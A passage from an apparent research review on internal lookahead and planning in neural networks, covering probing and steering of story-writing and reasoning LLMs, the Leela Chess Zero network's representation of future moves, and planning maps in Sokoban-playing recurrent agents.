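Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, added the control that Dong and colleagues' study lacked. They had four open models each write 500 stories from the prompt "Write a long story". Another language model picked out 23,355 events, about 12 per story, and labelled each as a change to a character's inner state, a relationship between characters, or the wider story world. Human annotators accepted 92% of the events in the 30 stories they checked.

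The researchers used linear probes on the model's activations at the end of each event to predict the labels of later events. They scored the probes by average precision, which is high when a probe ranks events that have a label above events that don't. They then trained the same kind of probe on text embeddings, numerical summaries of the story so far produced by a separate model. If the embeddings predict an event equally well, the activation probe's success is not evidence that the activations contain information beyond what is in the text.

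| Model | Gain over base rates, next event | Events ahead with a significant gain over base rates | Gain over the better text predictor, next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.229 | 1 to 5 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.213 | 1 to 7, and 9 | 0.041 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.282 | 1 to 9 | 0.081 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.190 | 1 to 4, and 6 | 0.081 |

Every model's activations appear to predict at least four events ahead when compared with base rates, but they reliably outperformed the text predictors only for the next event. The longer horizon may therefore reflect the situation in the story. If two characters have quarrelled, for example, their relationship is likely to change sooner or later, whoever continues the story. Even the shorter horizon extends well past the next word, because the next event began on average 344 characters, or several dozen tokens, after the previous one.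 A stronger text predictor might still remove the activations' advantage for the next event.

Jung and colleagues also steered OLMo along the probe's direction for relationship events, at every token of the story. At the second-highest strength, the share of such events rose by 17 percentage points, and fell by 24 when they reversed the direction. The highest strength had larger effects, but some stories became repetitive or contained no events. In Gemma, which had the most accurate probes, steering in either direction reduced the share of relationship events, and much of the text broke down.

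The OLMo result is causal evidence that the direction affects what kind of story the model writes. But constant steering could make each sentence a little more social without changing any plan. To test for a plan, researchers would have to change the activations at the end of one event and see whether the next event changes.

### The next step of written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the activations contain the answer before the written steps reach it. They used 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had trained on the tasks. Their probe passes one activation vector through a small trained network, then applies the logit lens if the target is a token or an answer.

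The clearest case is parity, where the model works through a sequence in writing to determine whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times. After the model had processed every digit but the last, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.51, which is about chance. After the last digit, the probability rose to 0.97 in the task-trained model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. The whole sequence was in the prompt from the start, so a model that computed even one digit ahead would have had the answer earlier. A task about whether two points lie on the same loop gave a similar result.

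For common-sense and general-knowledge questions, the probe could often predict the answer within the first few tokens. But these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the same model gave without reasoning, so Xu and colleagues call the early signal a gist rather than a precise plan. They also let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning when the early prediction was confident. It did so on 16% of common-sense questions and never on parity, and average accuracy across the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

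The horizon was also short when measured in tokens. In the task-trained model, the probe's top five guesses included the right token more than half the time only for the next two tokens. It predicted later tokens well only on tasks where the reasoning follows a rigid pattern. It could predict the total length of the reasoning for parity, but that length depends on the length of the input. It predicted length poorly on the loop task, where the length depends on the path between the two points. Input length could also explain some of Dong and colleagues' success at predicting length.

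Xu and colleagues made no interventions, so their evidence isn't causal. They also probed one position at a time, so their negative results don't rule out a plan spread over several positions.

### When the task demands a longer horizon

A model that can write down its steps has less need to look ahead. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) studied models that had to answer directly. They trained small 12-layer models on two artificial tasks, one using an invented grammar and the other finding a route through a network of points.

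They measured the horizon without training a probe to predict the future, because a probe can add its own computation. First, they collected the activations from the whole prompt, except those in the last layer. They trained a network to compress them into one of 256 codes, from which a second network had to reconstruct the originals as well as it could. They did the same, with 64 codes, for the last-layer activation at each later token. Then they counted how often each prompt code *a* occurred together with each later code *b*, and calculated their mutual information:

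$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This is zero if the two codes are independent and grows as one code reveals more about the other. The researchers divided each value by the largest in the same experiment, so the results show trends within a task but can't be compared between tasks.

On the grammar task, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. The route-finding task showed a different pattern. Its prompt listed the connections in random order, and the model had to write a route from point 1 to point 2. In the short version, the model had to choose two intermediate points, and the prompt code contained more information about the second intermediate point than the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to working backwards from the goal. Working backwards would be sensible because only two points connect to the goal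 and both lie on correct routes, whereas some of the starting point's connections don't lead to the goal. But this layout also makes the second intermediate point easier to look up, so the model may not have used that point to choose the first.

Each network contained two correct routes and at least one decoy that never reached the goal. For the problems a model solved, the researchers measured how much information the prompt code contained about the correct route the model didn't take, and divided it by the amount for a decoy. The ratio was 7.6 on short routes and 1.45 on longer ones with four points to choose. A variant trained to predict several tokens at once had ratios of 6.3 and 1.8. The models therefore retain some information about an alternative they don't use. As with "rabbit" and "habit", the experiment doesn't show whether they compare the alternatives.

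The study has no causal tests, and its measure of the horizon may not isolate planning. The prompt already determines which routes are correct, so a complete record of the prompt would share a lot of information with later tokens even if the model computed nothing in advance. The result depends on which information is kept when nearly 600,000 numbers are compressed into one of 256 codes. The comparison between routes is more persuasive, because the unused route and the decoy are both in the prompt.

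### Planning in code

Causal evidence outside verse and grammar comes mainly from programming, where an early bracket or keyword can commit a model to one solution. Nainani and colleagues applied their test for planning to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 60 short Python problems its instruction-tuned version could solve. The model planned on 13 problems, improvised on 11, and received neither label on the other 36. It also improvised the carrot couplet, ending its line with "a crunchy habit".

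In one problem, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Just before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule, features for "1" were already active, although the "1" came eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed. In another problem, the model had to arrange digits into the largest possible number. Features for "sort" were active two tokens before the word. Without them, the model began a different program that never sorted the digits. In both cases, the model planned ahead by less than a line of code.

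A third example probably doesn't show planning over a much longer horizon, although it appears to. The model was writing a formula that contains "n+2", and Nainani and colleagues traced its plan for the "2" back to the word "find", more than 150 tokens earlier. But the model reads "find" before it reads what it has to find, so its activations at that word can't contain a plan for this formula. Changing those activations may have altered the program for some other reason. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some features passed their test even though only one of the ten tokens each feature promoted most was a future token and the rest seemed unrelated.

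Nainani and colleagues also tested the base version of the model, before instruction tuning. It solved all 11 problems on which the tuned version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned version had planned. On the formula problem, features for a minus sign competed with those for "2", and suppressing the minus-sign features led the base model to the right formula. They suggest that instruction tuning helps a model choose among plans it could already form. With so few problems, the planned ones may also have been harder.

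### Evaluating a move without choosing it

Agents, which act over many steps, also show a gap between what a model represents and what it does. In the grid experiment by Luo and colleagues described earlier, the best move often ranked first in the model's activations even though the model chose another. The probe detected an evaluation of the next move, which is part of planning, but it did not detect a planned sequence of moves. The grid was also small, so the distances were short.

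In their shopping task, Luo and colleagues measured value differently. They estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the same model continue from that click 40 times and averaging the results. The probe was right and the model wrong in 40% to 44% of cases, and the reverse occurred in 8% to 13%. Matching the words of the request to those of the product was already a strong predictor, so some of the probe's success may come from reading that match.

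Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found a similar gap on formal planning questions. Probes classified proposed answers as valid or invalid with an average accuracy of 0.66, compared with 0.50 for the models' own judgements. A planning horizon measured by decoding can therefore be longer than the one that guides a model's behaviour.

### Can a system plan in constant time per token?

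Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has argued that a system that spends constant time on each token can't do principled planning. Planning in general requires searching through sequences of actions. If there are *b* possible actions at each step, there are $b^d$ sequences of *d* steps, so the work can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The computation a language model does for each token doesn't grow with the problem's difficulty. On this argument, the model can't be carrying out the search and must be producing plausible plans from patterns in its training data.

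Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, but the number of layers is fixed, which limits how many operations the model can perform one after another before it writes a token. Xu and colleagues found that, without written reasoning, their models did little better than chance on the parity and loop tasks, which is consistent with such a limit.

The argument rules out a general method that solves problems of any size in one pass, but a network could still look a few steps ahead. When *b* and *d* are small, $b^d$ is small too, and a network can consider many possibilities in parallel or learn a shortcut for a particular task. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' models found the short routes 92% of the time without writing any intermediate steps. Accuracy fell to 60% on the longer routes, as one might expect with a fixed amount of computation. But the variant trained to predict several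 tokens reached 85% with the same number of layers at inference, so training accounted for part of the difficulty. Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming requires even less computation, since the model only has to hold one candidate briefly.

Written reasoning gives a model more computation to work with. Each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer, so a solution of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes, and each can build on the results of earlier ones. The time per token stays nearly constant, but the total grows with the length of the reasoning, which the model can adapt to the problem. In the parity task, the running count is in the text and each step adds one digit, so a model with a horizon of one step can solve a problem that takes many steps.

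More steps help only if the model uses them well. Huang and colleagues gave 11 models with up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 planning questions of eight kinds. The results fitted two separate abilities better than one. In their statistical model, the probability of a correct answer is

$$p = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2)$$

where each θ is a model's ability, each *b* is the question's difficulty on that ability, and σ converts the difference into a probability. Because the two terms are multiplied, strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in the other.

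The first ability covers local questions, such as whether an action is possible and what it would change, and it improved with model size and written reasoning. The second covers questions about the whole problem, such as whether any sequence of actions can reach a given state, and it barely improved. The researchers also gave the models files for recording visited states and dead ends. Of the eight models that could use the files, seven were no more accurate overall than with ordinary written reasoning. To show that a state is unreachable, a model has to rule out every route to it, which requires the systematic search that Kambhampati had in mind. A model can carry out that search in written reasoning, but these fairly small models mostly didn't.

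## Does a chess network look ahead when it runs no search?

Planning is easier to study in chess puzzles than in ordinary text. Each puzzle has a known best line of play, so researchers know which future moves to look for, whereas they can seldom be sure which later word a language model should be preparing. Jenner and colleagues studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally searches through many continuations before choosing a move. They switched the search off and had the network choose each move in a single forward pass.

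By the researchers' count, the network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2. It keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. One output, the value head, uses all 64 vectors to estimate the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Another, the policy head, chooses the move. It scores each possible move from just two vectors, those for the piece's starting square and its target square, where it lands. If the network keeps information about the present move on the squares involved, it might do the same for future moves, so the researchers looked there.

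The network plays well even without search. On the chess website Lichess, an account that uses only the policy head of a slightly smaller network has reached ratings above 2600, far better than most amateurs but below the best human players. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a version of the square-as-token design raised the full engine's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, by more than 100 points. The resulting engines beat Stockfish, the usual computer champion, in elite tournaments.

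### A search compressed into one pass

Leela's network runs no search in these experiments, but it learned to play from the results of search. Any lookahead inside it may therefore be a compressed version of that search rather than planning the network developed without search to learn from.

The full engine uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position. As *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* explains, each round starts at the current position and works down the tree. At every position, it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

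$$q(a) + w\,p(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{T}}{1+n(a)}$$

Here *q*(*a*) is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move, *p*(*a*) is the probability the policy head gives the move, *n*(*a*) is the number of times the search has visited it, *T* is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and *w* is a weight. The first term favours moves that have led to positions with high evaluations, and the second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When a round reaches a new position, the value head evaluates it, and the engine includes the result in the average for every move on the path.

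Leela's training games come from self-play. After the engine has searched a position, the share of visits that each move received, π(*a*), becomes the target for the policy head. Training adjusts the network's own probabilities *p*(*a*) to reduce

$$-\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log p(a)$$

The network therefore learns to predict, in one pass, how a search would distribute its visits. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches guided by an earlier Leela network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* ran the same kind of search on chess puzzles, and it typically stopped after a little over 800 visits, whose outcome the network has to approximate in a single forward pass.

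Training a network to reproduce another system's output is called distillation. The visit counts give the network the search's conclusions but not the lines that led to them, so it has to reach the same answers in its own way, perhaps by looking ahead internally or by recognising familiar patterns. Because an explicit planner supplied the answers, Leela is weaker evidence that planning can arise unaided than Sokoban agents trained only on reward are. It is more relevant to the question of a cap on search, since a network trained on the results of a deep search might keep some of that depth after a designer shortens the search.

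### A knight sacrifice and a rook on h4

In these studies, a "move" is one side's turn, so the player solving the puzzle makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

Jenner and colleagues illustrate their experiments with a puzzle in which White moves a knight to g6, checking the black king on h8. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with the pawn from h7, which opens the column of squares in front of the king. White then checkmates with a rook on h4. A player who considered only the first move would see White give away a knight.

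The researchers used activation patching to find where the network holds the information that makes the sacrifice work. Their corrupted board differed from the real one at h6, a square between the rook's destination and the king. As expected, patching h6 had the strongest effect in the early layers. In the middle layers, patching h4 became important, although the rook wouldn't reach that square until the third move. In the late layers, patching g6 had the strongest effect, since the policy head reads that square to score the knight move.

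The same sequence appeared across 22,500 puzzles. The researchers measured each effect as a fall in the log odds of the correct move, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the network gives it. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the corrupted square and the targets of the first and third moves averaged only 0.55. The second move's square was not comparably important. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that the opponent's reply may be obvious in most of the puzzles.

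Information on h4 can affect the choice of the knight move only if it reaches g6. To find the route, Jenner and colleagues patched the network's 360 attention heads one at a time. Patching L12H12, head 12 in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. An attention head assigns a weight to every pair of squares, 4,096 in all, which determines how much information moves between them. In 29.8% of the puzzles, L12H12's largest weight was for moving information from the third move's target square to the first move's.

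They then set that single weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. This is strong evidence that information travels from the future move to the present one, especially because the network computes about 1.5 million attention weights in each pass. But the effect was this large in only a minority of puzzles. In the rest, the information may travel by other routes, or the network may not need it.

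Other heads seem to compute what the third move would achieve. The researchers identified 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. In the example, they would stop the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except back to the rook's starting square. The network could still represent the rook's move to h4, but not what the rook would attack from there. They tested this on puzzles whose solutions continue past the third move, and in 60% of them the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for the wrong type of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

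Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's target square. It takes the first move's target square $t_1$ as given and computes a score for every square *y*:

$$\text{score}(y) = h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1} + c$$

The vectors *h* are the network's activations on the two squares, and *U*, *V* and *c* are learned. The probe's form imitates how an attention head compares two squares. This is the probe mentioned earlier that reached 92% accuracy after layer 12.

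The probe is the most direct sign that the network represents a future move, but it doesn't show that the network uses that information. Jenner told Daniel Filan in the podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* that subtracting the probe's direction often damaged the network's play, but so did other changes of similar size. The researchers also have no experiment in which adding a vector makes the network prepare a different future move that they chose, as injecting the "rabbit" feature did in verse. The evidence that Leela uses the third move comes from the patching and attention experiments, in which damaging this information impaired the network's choice of move.

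### How the puzzles were chosen

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept 2.5%. They discarded any puzzle in which a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to one of the player's correct moves. This removed positions that simple pattern recognition could probably solve. They also kept only puzzles in which Leela gave every correct move at least 50% probability, because when Leela fails a puzzle, researchers don't know which wrong line to look for. Finally, they required the weak network to assign a high probability to the opponent's reply, so that there was only one plausible third move to detect.

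These filters make the experiments possible, but they also favour positions where lookahead is likely to show up. Sacrifices are over-represented. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a piece that the player has just offered. The effects were generally much weaker when the two squares differed. In those puzzles, zeroing the special weight in L12H12 did less damage than removing the head's other weights, so the backward path through this head may be mainly a mechanism for sacrifices.

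We can't tell from the results how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game. In a forum post about the paper, Jenner wrote that the mechanisms seemed much rarer in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in normal ones. Even some of the selected puzzles showed no effect. Jenner guessed, in conversation with Filan, that some lookahead always takes place but often makes no difference because simpler heuristics already give the right move.

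### Longer lines and competing moves

Cruz repeated the tests for the fifth and seventh moves, adding about 2,200 puzzles with seven-move solutions. In the longest puzzles, the probes were less accurate for more distant moves. For the seventh move, they did only slightly better than probes on a random network, and patching its target square had a small effect. Cruz concludes that seven moves is near the network's limit. The seven include the present move, so the seventh is six turns away, and three of those turns are the player's own.

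The results for the fifth move were clearer, but they depended on which moves shared a target square. The fifth move's target square mattered most when the third and fourth moves landed on the same square and the fifth went elsewhere, as when the opponent captures a piece and the player attacks elsewhere, and least when the fourth and fifth moves shared a square. The third move showed the same pattern relative to the first two, and the seventh showed it less clearly.

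L12H12 also carried information back from the fifth move's square in some puzzles, and weakly from the seventh's in a few. The network therefore seems to reuse one mechanism at several distances instead of learning a separate rule for each. Exceptions included one type of five-move puzzle. A neighbouring head, L12H17, was more active in puzzles that didn't end in checkmate.

Search involves considering alternatives, not just following one line several moves deep. To study alternatives, Cruz looked through more than four million puzzles for positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and both had predictable continuations, and found only 609. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. The network must therefore represent both lines to some degree, and information about each line's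 later move affects its choice of first move.

The shift towards the other move is limited evidence that the network compares the two, because the policy head's probabilities must add up to 1. If the intervention makes one of two leading moves less likely, the other will usually become more likely even without an explicit comparison. L12H12 also seemed to carry information within each line but not between lines. The samples were small, with 36 to 111 positions in each group of puzzles that Cruz analysed.

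Jenner described to Filan an unpublished test that comes closer to showing that the network compares moves. The test used puzzles in which either of two first moves led to checkmate. When the researchers interfered with one of the moves, the network still evaluated the position as winning, but when they interfered with both, it no longer did. One would expect this if the value head takes the better of two options, which is an important part of search. However, the researchers set up only a handful of these puzzles and never ran a systematic experiment.

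Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, looked for the same kind of parallel processing in BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. They used transcoders to break the MLPs into features and a related method to do the same for attention. For each candidate move, they removed features one at a time to find the 100 that most affected its probability. They then measured how far the sets for the top two moves, $V_1$ and $V_2$, overlapped:

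$$O = \frac{|V_1 \cap V_2|}{|V_1 \cup V_2|}$$

The average overlap was 7.05%, so the two moves shared roughly 13 of their 100 features. It was 1.63% when the network strongly preferred one move and 8.39% when it was undecided. Features also mainly influenced others in their own set. When the network was confident, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, but later features for the rival move by 1.8%.

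BT4 therefore processes several candidate moves at once, largely separately. But the policy head scores each move from the squares it starts and ends on, which would encourage this separation even if the network judged every move by simple heuristics. Many of the features also represent plain facts, such as where a pawn stands or which squares a rook defends, so a separate set of features doesn't necessarily represent a future line of play. Lin and colleagues did recover the lookahead that Jenner and colleagues described, but in only one example.

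Together, these experiments show that Leela networks represent future moves, use them in some positions and process more than one candidate. They don't show a general tree search. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but also points out that it could look ahead without search, by examining one promising line and falling back on a safe move if that line fails.

### Lookahead or a very detailed pattern

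A commenter on Jenner's post questioned whether the results show lookahead at all. Leela might have learned that a knight move to g6 tends to work when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn the exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4. A network that had learned such a multi-move pattern would also depend on information about h4, so patching that square would impair its choice of move in the same way.

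On this view, a network that looks ahead differs from one that relies on patterns in how it handles new cases. Suppose a bishop could block the rook's check, but no training game had included a piece that could do so. The network that relies on patterns would play the knight move anyway, while the one that looks ahead could find the block by applying what it has learned about how bishops move.

Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary between planning and pattern matching. A network might recognise the blocked checkmate only on these exact squares. It might also recognise it anywhere on the same column, or recognise any rook checkmate, or even a rook that traps a queen instead of a king. Each step makes the pattern more general and more like an algorithm. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle and argued that the attention heads do a similar job across a broad range of positions.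 Cruz's finding that L12H12 works similarly at several distances supports this reply, but Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't determine whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

The commenter didn't think the argument needed a sharp boundary and proposed a thought experiment. Developers would train a network to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, but leave one tactical theme out of the checkmate training. The network would still learn to choose the right moves for that theme. If it looked ahead, it could follow those moves to the final position and recognise the mate, whereas a network that only matched patterns would not have learned to connect the theme with checkmate.

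The critic later ran a simpler test on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with a single winning move. The network found the first move in slightly more than half. If it had calculated the forced win, its value head should have given a high probability of winning. But for the checkmate problems it solved, that probability was only about 40%, compared with about 30% for those it missed. Longer mates were also no harder for the network than shorter ones, though they are harder for people and search programs. The critic concluded that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of the network's success, but accepted that a mixture of patterns and occasional lookahead would fit the results.

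Jenner suggested that many of the composed problems were too hard for the network, which may have found a natural-looking first move without knowing why it worked. The original study used a weak-network filter meant to exclude such lucky successes. On the filtered puzzles, Jenner and colleagues also found that patching the third move's square lowered the value head's estimate of winning, so the evaluation does depend on the future move in those puzzles. Neither set is representative, because composed problems often look unlike positions from real games and the filtered puzzles favour lookahead. The two sides have similar views on Leela's overall strength, since Jenner thinks it quite plausible that lookahead accounts for only a small part of it.

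### Right moves that the last layers discard

Even when lookahead produces the right move, Leela may not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* adapts the logit lens to Leela by cancelling the contributions of the later layers and passing the result to the policy head, which gives a choice of move at every layer. In a tournament between these partial networks, the rating rose from 1082 after layer 10 to 2268 for the complete network, so the late layers usually improve play a great deal.

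But in some puzzles the later layers make the network's choice of move worse. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, the researchers found 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an earlier layer ranked the correct move first but the final output didn't. About 87% involved a sacrifice. In 68% of them, the network preferred a quiet move.

A correct move might appear in a middle layer by luck, so the researchers repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect, and the probe found that square up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The researchers also zeroed the single weight in L12H12 on forgotten puzzles where patching revealed lookahead and the correct move still ranked first one layer before the end. This removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them. Lookahead therefore helps produce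 at least some of the answers the network discards.

The change often comes very late. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, which leaves only the final MLP to displace it. To find out what the late layers favour, the researchers used hand-written measures from an old version of Stockfish, such as the safety of the king. For each measure *c*, they calculated the change that a layer's preferred moves would bring about on average:

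$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer ℓ gives move *m*, and $\Delta c_m$ is how much the move changes the measure. Late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's king and reduced the opponent's threats.

The researchers then steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats. They chose the layer and strength on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, where steering fixed 519 failures and caused 129 new ones. With the same settings, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Steering in random directions had far less effect, so a preference for safe play very probably contributes to the failures.

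The steering result is weaker evidence that lookahead produced every recovered answer. In the separate set, steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved without it. Puzzle solutions are often aggressive, so steering towards aggressive moves can produce the right one even if the network had not already worked it out.

BT4 has a similar weakness. In one position that Lin and colleagues studied, White could give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and ranked a pawn capture higher. The probability of the checkmate rose to 91.7% when the researchers removed White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, and to 90.6% when they switched off a single feature that detects that pawn. They attribute the low initial probability to the network giving too much weight to defence, although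 this is one position and the checkmate takes only one move.

Leela's training target doesn't explain the forgotten puzzles. When the researchers behind *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* ran the training search on them, it gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. Had these positions come up in training, the network would have learned from nearly perfect answers. They probably never did, so the network applied a preference for safety that suits most games. The researchers then gave the engine its search back, with different limits on the number of positions it could examine:

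| Positions searched | Forgotten puzzles in which the engine plays the correct first move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 8 | 53.7% |
| 32 | 78.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% |
| 800 | 97.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% |

Distillation has therefore given the network only part of the search's ability. Even a search of eight positions corrects more than half of these errors, because it can follow the sacrifice and evaluate the resulting position.

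## Can an agent trained only on reward learn to plan?

Agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban are a cleaner test than Leela of whether planning can arise unaided, because Leela learned from the results of a search. The best-studied Sokoban agent learned by trial and error from a numerical reward, without examples of searches or solved puzzles. Yet researchers can read routes for the boxes from its activations many moves before it pushes the boxes, and can change what it does by changing those routes.

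### A puzzle with irreversible mistakes

In Sokoban, an agent walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. It can't pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the level is lost. Other mistakes take longer to show, such as pushing a box onto the nearest target when that blocks the only corridor to another. Most of the research uses Boxoban, a collection of computer-generated levels with four boxes, four targets and at most 8 × 8 squares of open floor. The median solution in its main training set takes 30 moves.

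The agent receives 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It loses 1 for taking a box off a target and a small amount for every move. Training adjusts the network's weights θ in the direction

$$(g - v)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a)$$

where π(*a*) is the probability the network gave to the action it took, *g* is the total reward that followed, and *v* is the total it had expected. The expected total comes from a value function, which the agent learns at the same time. Actions that turn out better than expected become more likely. This kind of training is model-free, which means the agent has no separate model that predicts the result of a move and no search program to try moves out.

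### The DRC agent

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) examined whether an agent trained only on reward could learn to plan without any structure designed for planning. Its network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is recurrent, so it carries an internal state from one move to the next. An LSTM is a common recurrent component with learned gates that control what its memory keeps. A ConvLSTM arranges this memory as a grid, which here has a position for each square of the puzzle. It updates every position with the same small filters, called kernels, which combine information from that position and its neighbours.

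The version that researchers have studied most has three ConvLSTM layers and runs through all three of them three times before each move. If *f* is one pass through the layers, *i* is the encoded picture of the board and *s* is the state, then

$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)$$

This gives the network nine layers of computation in sequence for each move, and the next move starts from the resulting state.

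The DRC is a flat network, even though it has three layers and makes several passes. All of the layers update on every pass, and none is designed to set subgoals for another. If the agent treats near and distant moves differently, it has learned to do so.

After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of new levels. A large ResNet, a standard image-processing network without recurrence, solved 96%. An agent with built-in forward simulation solved 84%, and a network with a planning algorithm built into its structure solved 56%. Guez and colleagues then made the DRC wait up to ten turns before its first move, which raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. They judged planning by behaviour, so they counted this benefit from extra thinking time as evidence of planning, along with the agent's ability to learn from few levels and handle more boxes than it had trained on.

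### Reading a plan from each square

Bush and colleagues trained probes on a DRC's activations to find out whether heuristics could explain this behaviour. For each square, they used the activations there to predict whether the agent would later step onto the square and, if so, from which direction. They also predicted whether it would later push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction. Each prediction had five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct values depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers labelled each position after the episode had ended.

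A probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square, so it had little opportunity to work out a route itself. It still did far better than probes given the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input hardly improved the probes, which suggests that the network stores its prediction for a square at that square.

The predictions for all the squares form a map of arrows. The arrows usually join into paths from boxes to targets, and often form a solution to the whole level early in the episode. The maps contain mistakes, mostly in the agent's own walking routes. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent mainly plans where the boxes will go and then fits its walking to that plan.

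In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and measured how far ahead such a map reaches. Their probe for box directions correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 moves before they happened. This horizon is much longer than any with causal support in the language models or in Leela, although the units differ and many of the 50 moves are just walking. The arrows also show where each box will go but not when, so the agent may not have worked out the next 50 moves in order.

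### Growing a route from both ends

Bush and colleagues read the map after each internal pass to see how the plan forms, using levels they designed to make the process visible. Short pieces of route first appear beside boxes and targets. On later passes, the pieces beside boxes grow forward and those beside targets grow backward. When two pieces meet, they form a complete route for a box. Several routes can grow during the same pass. Bush and colleagues compare this process to parallel bidirectional search.

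Bidirectional search is efficient because each half has less distance to cover. A search from one end may have to consider all $b^d$ sequences of *d* steps with *b* options each, whereas two searches that meet in the middle need only about $2b^{d/2}$. With four options and ten steps, that is 2,048 instead of more than a million. The DRC gains less because it doesn't list sequences one by one, but a route that grows from both ends still needs roughly half as many passes. The route can grow in parallel because the convolutions update every square at once, while an ordinary search program extends one position at a time.

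The maps also change in ways that suggest the network evaluates its plans. In one level, the first map showed a box going down a short corridor to a target, which couldn't work because the box would have stopped the agent from getting into position to push it further. Over the next few passes, a longer route replaced it. In other levels, the map first showed two boxes going to the same target, then redirected one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the map changed to a detour. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the map changed only in some cases. Routes also formed on boards that didn't contain the agent. These examples were selected, so they show what the network can do but not how often.

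### Making the agent follow another plan

To test whether the agent uses the map, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which it could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Left alone, it took the short one. They then changed the activations *g* at chosen squares by adding the probe's vector for the prediction they wanted:

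$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for one direction at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the intervention with vectors from untrained probes.

| Layer changed | Long walking path (untrained probe) | Long box route (untrained probe) |
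|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (33.7%) | 56.2% (31.5%) |
| 2 | 90.1% (29.8%) | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| 3 | 98.8% (27.8%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The researchers marked only the first step of the long route, and in the examples they show, the rest then appeared on the map. The agent therefore seems to have built a new plan around the inserted step. But some of the effect may come from closing the short route, which would leave the agent only one way to go.

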